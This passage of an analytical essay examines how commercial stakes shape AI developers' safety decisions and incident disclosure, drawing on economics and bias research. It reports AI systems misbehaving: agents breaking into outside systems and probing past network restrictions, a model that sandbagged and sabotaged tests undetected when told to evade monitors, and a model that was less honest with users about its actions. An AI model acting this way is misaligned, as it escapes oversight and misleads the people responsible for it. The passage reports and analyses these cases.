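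OpenAI already had reasons to worry about how people were using ChatGPT. Since March, its leaders had been receiving emails from users who believed the chatbot was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. In a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the company had found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who were already struggling may have used it more. Altman said that users' attachment to particular models felt different from and stronger than their attachment to earlier technology, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

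GPT-4o was also commercially valuable. People inside OpenAI credited it with helping to sharply increase daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by To Vima in February 2026. When Altman announced its return, he said OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. In October he said publicly that the model was harming some users, but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

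When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, it said it had kept the model available because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said that newer models now had better personalities and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. However, people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had given another reason in internal meetings, which was that they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. By then OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits, which a judge had just consolidated, over users who had killed themselves or suffered other serious harm. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface after the retirement, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

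Removing the model also carried risks. One man told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, and a former therapist who used it feared that removing it could lead to suicides.

### Changing the rules in advance

A developer can avoid some of these conflicts by loosening its own rules before a difficult case arises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to let it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. It promised to announce any change, to stay more protective than the rival, and to make the change only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The argument is coherent, but OpenAI would be judging the risk while a competitor was already selling its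 model and OpenAI could lose customers with every week of delay.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports two explanations from inside the company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

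Karnofsky's remark is unusually direct evidence that a financial stake can put pressure on a technical finding. It can also support the revision, since a rule may well produce less honest test results if an honest one would be ruinously expensive for the company. But Anthropic relieved the pressure by removing the consequence, and outsiders can no longer hold it to its promise.

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. The group claims more broadly that companies seem to set aside safety commitments when they conflict with releasing a model. Its other examples vary widely in strength.

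In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding. This is the clearest of the examples because xAI had just set the limit itself. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls that figure an honesty rate. If it is instead a rate of lying, it is just under the limit.

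GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for hacking ability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard, but called the framework ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It had no robust way to measure that ability, so even on its own reading, it released the model without being able to tell reliably whether the safeguards were required. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

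The case against Google is weaker. Google had promised to run new safety tests whenever an update materially improved a model's performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then said it had run additional tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. That seems plausible, but the commitment Gallagher cites is to run tests, and Google may have kept it without publishing the results.

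A watchdog that looks for broken commitments tends to miss the ones companies keep, and OpenAI kept an important one that summer.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had already paused an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that kept trying to get round its restrictions. OpenAI cut off staff access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. By the time OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) on 20 July, some staff had been using the model again for several weeks.

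An OpenAI employee who posts as roon pointed out that this pause had slowed the company's own work. Mowshowitz praised the pause but objected that OpenAI had resumed using a severely misaligned model under better monitoring without removing its tendency to break out.

A larger pause followed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also reports that its largest planned training run and many jobs involving Astra, its next flagship model, were still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability, at which OpenAI had committed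 in its framework to pause development. In this case, OpenAI kept its commitment even though doing so interrupted work on an important model.

Customers noticed little because work on commercial products continued. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones (quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary on the pause).

### Releasing Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after determining that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to contain anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately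 do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the longer system card, in which OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Forkast reports that a measure of how well the model can control its own chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. This is bad news for anyone relying on the monitors, although Forkast describes it as an improvement.

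OpenAI gave several reasons for going ahead. Most of the evasion occurred in tests where people had told the model to evade. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, which took significant computing power.

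The number of flags is less reassuring than it looks because, if the monitors rely on a model's written reasoning, a model that reveals less there will get fewer flags even if it behaves no better. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings, a warning that would have been more useful to customers on the first day.

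The release seems to have been within OpenAI's rules, though those rules leave a lot to its judgement. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. The framework has three tiers of loss-of-control risk, and one sign of the second tier is the ability to reliably evade chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. The company may release a model in a higher tier if it decides the remaining risk is acceptable and writes down why.

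There is no public record of what OpenAI's leaders said to each other about revenue before the release. Forkast attributes the less readable reasoning to a design called recurrent depth. If Forkast is right, OpenAI made the important trade-off when it chose that design, and by September it was deciding whether to shelve a finished flagship model.

### A second pause, a cancelled model and the bill

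On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and decided not to resume training the model involved. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, until it had checked the repair and attacked its own systems to look for other gaps. India.com's *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that the company expects it will need to pause again as other problems emerge.

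Days later OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, although it had a more capable product almost ready to sell and had planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was also more deceptive, not always telling users honestly what it had done, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026).

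Outsiders can estimate only some of these costs. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and even $15 million is only about three hours of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. The new monitoring is a heavier burden, adding roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Delay may cost OpenAI the most, because rivals can use the time to catch up or pull ahead, but in August its executives gave no estimate of how long the new procedures would delay the company.

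These decisions rule out the claim that developers always put the next release first. They are weaker evidence against the claim that developers demand more proof of danger before stopping than a neutral person would. Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that in the August pause OpenAI was simply acting rationally in its own interest, because models that hack their way out of tests are poor products and a legal liability. Mowshowitz accepted much of this but still thought OpenAI deserved credit, since a company has to start somewhere. When safety and profit both favor caution, an outsider can't tell from a cautious decision which one motivated the company.

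The type of income a pause puts at risk also matters. OpenAI's training pauses threatened future products, while the company kept earning from those already on sale. On 29 September, four days after the second pause became public, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", a line of always-on agents powered by Astra. The rollback of April 2025 didn't interrupt sales either, because users got an older version of the same model. None of these cases shows what OpenAI would do if safety required it to withdraw a profitable product without a replacement.

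### Would someone without the stake have decided differently?

A financial stake has changed a decision if someone without that stake would have chosen differently given the same evidence. A bad outcome doesn't prove this, because someone without the stake could have made the same mistake.

The April 2025 update comes fairly close to meeting this test. Users would have lost very little if OpenAI had delayed a routine update by a week, and a neutral person would probably have used the time to find out what was bothering the testers. But a laboratory with nothing to sell might also have trusted good test results over the testers' vague unease. The commercial stake probably had more influence earlier, when OpenAI began to treat daily return visits as a sign of quality. It didn't make the lack of a sycophancy evaluation inevitable, because Anthropic, which also sells a chatbot, had developed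 one in 2022. The choice to fall back on the March version is harder to judge without knowing how much better the earlier versions behaved.

The evidence that commercial stakes influenced OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o is weaker for the model's return in August than for keeping it on sale later. A doctor with no shares in OpenAI might well have restored the model in August to spare attached users a sudden loss, but would probably also have set an end date that depended on harm. Altman made it depend on usage, and he kept the model on sale after saying publicly that it was hurting people. Of all these cases, the months from October to February provide the best evidence that the stake changed what the company did, although users' pleas to keep the model were an independent reason for delay.

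A neutral person could have chosen to release Astra because of its better alignment results, or to wait because they doubted those results could be trusted while the monitors were getting weaker. It is just as hard to tell whether commercial stakes shaped Anthropic's revised policy, because a person who cared only about safety might also fear that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. xAI's exception looks worse, because it is hard to see why anyone without a product to release would set a limit on lying and then waive it a week later.

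The pauses can be judged by whether a neutral person would have stopped sooner. Such a person would probably have halted the hacking test that staff let continue on 27 June. OpenAI stopped the internal model without any public pressure, and a neutral person might have disagreed only about when to bring it back. Someone with no stake would also have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI made that decision while several states were investigating it, when releasing a more deceptive model would have been a commercial risk too.

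## When does it pay a company to stay silent?

When a company discovers a failure that nobody else knows about, reporting it costs an amount r, which includes fines, lawsuits, lost customers and the time of the staff who deal with them. Staying silent costs nothing unless the failure comes out, in which case the company pays a larger amount, c, because it is also penalized for concealing it. If the chance of the failure coming out is p, silence costs p × c on average. It pays to stay silent when p × c is less than r.

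Suppose a developer learns that its AI agent broke into a supplier's computer, and the supplier hasn't noticed. Reporting the break-in would cost the developer $60 million. Hiding it and getting caught would cost $200 million, but the chance of getting caught is only 10%. Silence would therefore cost $20 million on average, a third of the cost of reporting, so a developer that cared only about money would keep quiet.

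Any one of three changes would make reporting and staying silent equally expensive. The chance of discovery could rise to 30%, perhaps because the supplier keeps good logs. The cost of getting caught could rise to $600 million, if many customers would leave over a cover-up. Or the cost of reporting could fall to $20 million, if regulators and customers were more forgiving of companies that came forward.

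The chance of discovery depends partly on how many people know. If ten employees know about the break-in and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10%. With 36 employees, the chance passes 30%, and the company no longer benefits from staying silent.

A company that fears a rare but very large loss will report sooner than this arithmetic, which uses averages, implies. More importantly, the company counts harm to other people only if it expects to pay for it. If the supplier loses $500 million and never learns why, the developer's calculation includes none of that loss.

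Nobody has good figures for r and c in AI, but some exist for hacking. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) covers 276 attacks on listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. When a company disclosed an attack itself, its shares fell by 0.7% on average over the following month. When a company knew about an attack and kept quiet until outsiders found out, its shares fell by 3.6%. At face value, getting caught costs about five times as much as reporting, so silence pays if the chance of discovery is below about 20%. However, the hidden attacks were also more severe by other measures, so disclosing them would probably have cost more than 0.7%. In that case, silence would pay even at somewhat higher chances of discovery. The study also couldn't include attacks that stayed hidden.

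### Why outsiders don't always assume the worst

Some economists have argued that silence shouldn't benefit a company, because outsiders will treat it as bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can't lie, but can be vague. If the seller says "at least six", buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so may as well give the exact number.

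The same reasoning would apply to AI developers. The one with the fewest failures would publish its record to stand out. The next best would then publish too, to avoid being grouped with developers that had worse records, and eventually only the worst would stay silent. Economists call this unravelling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, concluded that a salesman who can withhold data but can't falsify it does best by disclosing everything, because buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable. Milgrom noted that this relies on the extreme assumption that buyers can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders can't check that statement when an AI developer makes it, because the developer holds the logs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends independent checks on safety claims, which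 would reduce this problem.

Unravelling fails when outsiders can't tell whether a company has any news to hide. This argument goes back to *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985). Suppose there are 100 AI models, half of which have a serious flaw. Developers have tested 50 of them and found 25 sound and 25 flawed. They announce the 25 good results and say nothing about the other 75 models. Those 75 include 25 sound models that nobody has tested, so an outsider should give a model with no announcement a one-in-three chance of being sound. If outsiders knew that developers had tested every model, they would put that chance at zero. A developer that knows its model is flawed therefore benefits from silence, because outsiders may think the model hasn't been tested.

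*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains that an inconclusive test also gives a seller an excuse to stay silent. AI developers can have the same excuse, because their models may detect that they are being tested, which can make the results inconclusive.

Dye's argument also predicts that companies will disclose their milder failures and hide the worse ones. When a company says nothing, investors mark its shares down slightly in case it is concealing something. The company therefore gains by disclosing a failure only if doing so would cost it less than that markdown. This fits what Amir and colleagues found. They estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors see about a 40% chance that one has happened. The exact figure depends on a convenient assumption about how losses are distributed, but in general, the more investors suspect an attack, the more they mark down a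 silent company's shares. This may help explain why other developers reported break-ins in the weeks after OpenAI admitted the attack on Hugging Face, when outsiders had good reason to suspect that OpenAI's models weren't the only ones that had broken into other systems.

Even when a company clearly has information, people may not be suspicious enough of its silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple laboratory game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes, and the informed players correctly expected this. The public rarely gets such feedback about AI companies, because it seldom learns what a silent company knew.

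A company may also have an innocent reason to stay silent, which is that disclosure itself can be expensive. In the model in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), managers disclose only sufficiently good news if disclosure is expensive, even when investors know the managers are informed. A developer might keep quiet about a minor incident for this reason if it would have to spend weeks checking logs before it could publish anything reliable.

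### Choosing not to look

Before a company knows about a failure, it has usually decided how hard to look for one. If a legal duty to report begins when a company becomes aware of a failure, a company with weak monitoring has less to report.

Suppose the developer in the example hasn't yet searched its logs. A search would cost $5 million and has a 20% chance of finding a break-in like the one above. If the developer must report what it finds, and obeys, searching costs $17 million on average, which is $5 million for the search plus 20% of the $60 million cost of reporting. If it doesn't search, there is still a 20% chance that the break-in happened and, if it did, a 10% chance that it comes out some other way. Even if that would cost the full $200 million, the average cost of not searching is only $4 million. The search therefore makes financial sense only if it brings other benefits worth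 at least $13 million, such as the chance to repair the model before it does more damage.

Without a duty to report, the developer could search and then hide what it found, at an average cost of $9 million. Other benefits worth $5 million would be enough to justify the search. In this example, the duty to report makes the developer less likely to search.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) found the same effect in a more general model. Testing is more valuable to a company when disclosure is voluntary, because it can advertise good results and keep bad ones to itself. Mandatory disclosure lets the public learn whatever the company knows but gives the company less reason to find out, so either rule can be better for society.

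The problem would disappear if governments could dictate exactly how much testing companies do, but safety rules usually cover only some of the possible tests. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for anyone heavier. Mattress makers had to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. An AI rule that listed particular tests would probably have similar gaps, and AI models change much faster than either of these products.

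Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. In their model, this removes the difference between the two disclosure rules, because customers always receive compensation and so don't need to know the risk in advance. Strict liability helps less when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer, because a victim who can't identify the developer can't claim compensation.

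An earlier model by one of the same economists supports the opposite conclusion. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that sellers who can stay silent have too much incentive to gather information, and that mandatory disclosure benefits society. But some information only lets the seller learn sooner what the buyer would have learned anyway. A search that lets a developer repair a dangerous model is much more valuable, so less searching would be a loss.

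AI developers have their own reasons to search for faults in their models, because customers want models that follow instructions. But a developer will probably look hard for faults that customers would notice, and less hard for those they wouldn't, such as an agent secretly using somebody else's computer.

### Reducing penalties for companies that report

In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz quotes Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia. Laseter said the worst outcome would be for companies to hide vulnerabilities because they feared automatic punishment. The obvious remedy is a safe harbour that protects companies from such punishment when they disclose vulnerabilities.

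In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how much lower the penalty should be for those who report themselves. Suppose a regulator fines companies $100 million for a violation but catches only one violator in ten. The expected fine is $10 million, so a company will report itself if the fine for doing so is $10 million or slightly less. This makes the violation hardly more attractive, because a company still expects to pay almost the same amount. The regulator also saves the cost of investigating companies that have confessed.

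The discount in this example is about 90%. If the regulator caught half of all violators, a 50% discount would be enough. A company that confesses before anyone suspects it should therefore get a larger reduction than one that confesses after investigators have gathered evidence. Kaplow and Shavell thought the reductions on offer were often too small. They also noted that some violators stay silent because they underestimate their chance of being caught, some because they don't realise they have broken a rule, and some because they know they are unlikely to be detected. A developer with the only copy of the logs may well be in the last group.

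Offering leniency to companies that report their own failures doesn't remove the need for inspection. If a company has no chance of being caught, even a small fine for reporting gives it a reason to stay silent.

Kaplow and Shavell's model includes only legal penalties, but a company that reports a failure may also lose sales. If fines make up $15 million of the $60 million cost of reporting in the original example, and the regulator waives them completely, reporting still costs $45 million. That is more than twice the average cost of silence, so a safe harbour alone wouldn't make it pay to report.

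A government could also increase the penalty for concealment. In this case it would have to add $250 million, so that a 10% chance of paying $450 million matched the $45 million cost of reporting. But a penalty that applied only to companies that knew about a failure would give companies another reason not to look for one.

### When candour pays

The argument for expecting companies to be candid anyway is that customers, courts and employees will eventually punish a cover-up. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) describes an influential model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high to protect profitable future sales. Companies might be honest for the same reason. If the developer in the example expects $4 billion in future profits and would lose a tenth of them by getting caught, the cost of getting caught rises from $200 million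 to $600 million, and silence no longer pays.

Concern for its reputation gives a company reason to report a failure only if customers can find out about a cover-up, can take their business elsewhere, and punish the cover-up far more than the original failure. If the chance of discovery is 10%, getting caught has to cost the company at least ten times as much as reporting. If customers leave whenever they hear bad news, no matter who discloses it, a company with a reputation worth billions has a reason to hide the failure.

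The threat of lawsuits can also encourage silence. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Amir and colleagues summarise their own study and write that disclosing an attack leads to lawsuits almost automatically. They think this is probably the real reason for much of the silence, though companies usually say the attack was too minor to report. If a lawsuit would cost $50 million whether the company confessed or got caught, it adds $50 million to the cost of reporting but, at a 10% chance of discovery, only $5 million to the average cost of silence, so liability encourages disclosure only if courts punish concealment much more harshly than a failure the company reported itself.

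The study still offers some support for the optimists. Companies that disclosed attacks had more financial analysts following them and stronger corporate governance than companies that hid them. They were also more likely to be in high-tech industries, where the researchers expected a greater risk of lawsuits. High-tech companies differ from others in many ways, so this is weak evidence that the risk of lawsuits leads companies to disclose.

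The risk of leaks gives a company more reason to be candid if it expects many failures over the years than if it expects a single embarrassing accident. If each hidden failure has a 10% chance of coming out, and the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one of ten comes out is about 65%. Journalists or investigators who find one will then look for the others.

For a company to benefit from candour, outsiders must also be able to tell good monitoring from frequent failures. Suppose two developers each have models that cause 100 incidents. The first detects 80 and the second detects 20, and both report all the incidents they detect. A customer who compares the reports will think the first developer's models are four times as bad.

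The first developer could protect itself by publishing its detection rate along with its incident count, perhaps after planting known failures to see how many its monitors caught. A reader could then estimate that 80 incidents at an 80% detection rate means about 100 in total. To compare the two developers, the reader would need the same figure from the second, which has little reason to measure how many incidents it misses.

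## Does a financial stake bias people who mean to be honest?

A company can weigh the consequences of reporting a failure only after its staff have recognised it as one. Suppose an engineer reads in a log that an agent tried a password on a computer outside its test. This could be an attempted break-in, or the test could have been configured so badly that the agent couldn't tell where the test ended. If the engineer prefers the second explanation and sincerely comes to believe it, the company under-reports even though nobody decided to hide anything.

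Researchers have mostly studied this kind of bias by giving people a side in a dispute and then paying them to be accurate.

### Taking sides in a lawsuit

Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, randomly assigned people to act as plaintiff or defendant in the same court case. Both sides read the same material and predicted what the court would award. The plaintiffs predicted higher awards than the defendants, even though the researchers paid participants for accurate predictions. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have given about the same prediction on average if their roles had no effect.

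Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed this experiment and others like it. They concluded that people selectively evaluate evidence in favour of their own side, and that this makes negotiations break down. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had people bargain under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides. Strikes lasted longer when the bargainers' ideas of a fair deal were more biased towards themselves.

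Babcock and Loewenstein also found the bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, so it isn't limited to role-play. They reported that the bias could be reduced, and that bargainers then reached agreement more often.

### Asking for a private opinion

People who argue for a client in public might still know the truth privately. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this with 112 people recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. All four read the same information about a company for sale, and the agents advised their clients on its value.

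The agents then gave the experimenters a private valuation that neither client would see. The experimenters told them to be as impartial as they could and paid them an extra $3 if their figure was within $3 million of the $14 million at which a panel of professors had valued the company. The sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

The agents knew their role had affected their figures, but they badly underestimated how much. The sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. The two groups' average figures were roughly $3 million to $4 million away from the professors' valuation.

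How the agents were paid had no significant effect on their private valuations, although the researchers had expected agents with more money at stake to be more biased. Some agents received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some could earn a bonus that the client would award afterwards. Even agents on the flat fee, who could gain only by being accurate, favoured their client. In a second version, with another 112 people, every agent received the flat fee, and the gap was still about $5 million.

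This is weak evidence that the size of a stake doesn't matter, because there were only 56 agents in six groups, playing for a few dollars. It is better evidence that people can be biased without any financial stake. An engineer who owned no shares in an AI developer might still interpret a log in the company's favour because they worked there.

The agents may also have stuck to their public valuations to seem consistent. Moore and his co-authors accept this possibility but think working professionals would feel that pressure even more. A developer that has publicly blamed an incident on a configuration mistake faces similar pressure when new evidence arrives. Developers can resist it, as Anthropic did in September when it replaced an explanation of that kind with one less favorable to itself.

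The same paper includes an experiment on 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they were working for an investor who might buy into it. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second. Years of experience made no difference.

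These auditors had good reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". On the other hand, someone advising an investor has a reason to be strict, so a neutral auditor's approval rate might lie between the two groups' rates.

### Warning people about the conflict

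Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The hope is that people who know about a conflict will discount what they hear.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. They divided 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University into advisers, who could examine each jar closely, and estimators, who saw it from about three feet away for ten seconds. The estimators received an adviser's written suggestion and earned up to $5 for guessing the jar's value accurately. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In the second group, some of the estimators saw a note in large type disclosing the adviser's incentive. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

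| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

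Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. Cain, in a dissertation with the same title, gives two likely reasons. Advisers may expect a warned listener to discount their advice, and inflate it to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing. The estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but only by about $2.50, while the advice rose by $4.

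When estimators knew about the conflict, their average guess was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice offset a general tendency to undervalue the jars. Their individual guesses were more scattered, which made the typical error larger. The fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

Unlike those of the agents in the company sale, the coin-jar advisers' private estimates rose only slightly when they had a conflict, and the change could have been due to chance. Most of their exaggeration was therefore probably deliberate, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a warning than of honest mistakes.

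Cain tried to fix some of these weaknesses in a follow-up with 261 people, who estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers had to write any disclosure by hand. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested an average price of about $204,000, compared with $236,000 from those with an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 from those who had to disclose their conflict. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make them more accurate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported further experiments on strategic exaggeration and moral licensing, including one in which disclosure again backfired.

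Even a very specific warning can fail to protect people from a biased suggestion. Cain describes a test in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also learned that whoever supplied the suggestion was trying to push their answer in a particular direction. The students' answers still followed the suggestions, and the warnings had no significant effect.

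Other researchers have asked whether disclosure works better outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that experimental results are mixed and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. But they reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

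Readers of a system card already know that the developer sells the model, so formally disclosing the conflict would tell them little. They would still have to work out how much to discount the developer's account, and the students in these experiments were bad at that even in a simple guessing game.

### The signature that didn't make people honest

Asking people to sign a declaration of honesty before filling in a form, instead of afterwards, once looked like a promising and cheaper remedy. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, claimed that it makes people report more honestly. In their first experiment, 101 people solved number puzzles for $1 each and reported their own scores. According to the paper, 37% of those who signed at the top overstated their scores, compared with 79% of those who signed at the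 bottom. A second experiment with 60 people gave a similar result. The paper also described a field experiment with 13,488 car insurance policies, in which customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles per car than those who signed at the bottom, although higher mileage could raise their premiums.

Governments around the world tried to apply the finding. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues then ran six larger experiments with 5,794 people in total and found no effect (*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, 2020). One, with 1,235 people, directly repeated the original puzzle experiment. All five original authors joined in reporting the failure.

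They also noticed that the two groups' odometer readings in the insurance data already differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, six times the effect the original paper had claimed. They suggested that the random assignment might have failed, and published the data.

Outsiders who downloaded the file found evidence that somebody had fabricated the data. Most of it came from anonymous researchers, and the blog Data Colada published it in August 2021. In the data, customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, but not one had driven more than 50,000. Thousands of people had supposedly written down their mileage without rounding it. The journal published *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021) the following month.

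Two years later, the bloggers presented evidence in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2023) that somebody had also moved rows between groups in the spreadsheet for the first puzzle experiment. They connected this to one of the authors, Francesca Gino of Harvard. Another author, Dan Ariely, had supplied the insurance data, though the bloggers couldn't tell from the file who had fabricated it. Both deny fraud (*The Harvard professor and the bloggers*, 2023). Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties with star*, 2025), and in November 2026 a federal judge ruled against her lawsuit over that decision (Chen, *Federal Judge Sides With Harvard, Ends Francesca Gino's Tenure Lawsuit*, 2026).

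There is therefore no good evidence for asking engineers to sign a pledge at the top of an incident form. To their credit, the original authors reported that their own finding had failed, but they offered a fairly innocent explanation for the strange mileages. People with no stake in the paper looked at the same numbers and found fabrication. They could do so only because the data were public, and AI developers rarely publish their logs.

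Max Bazerman, one of the original authors, also co-wrote the 2010 study of agents and auditors. The bloggers' evidence doesn't implicate him in either alteration. The lawsuit experiments also found a similar bias.

### What happens in drug trials

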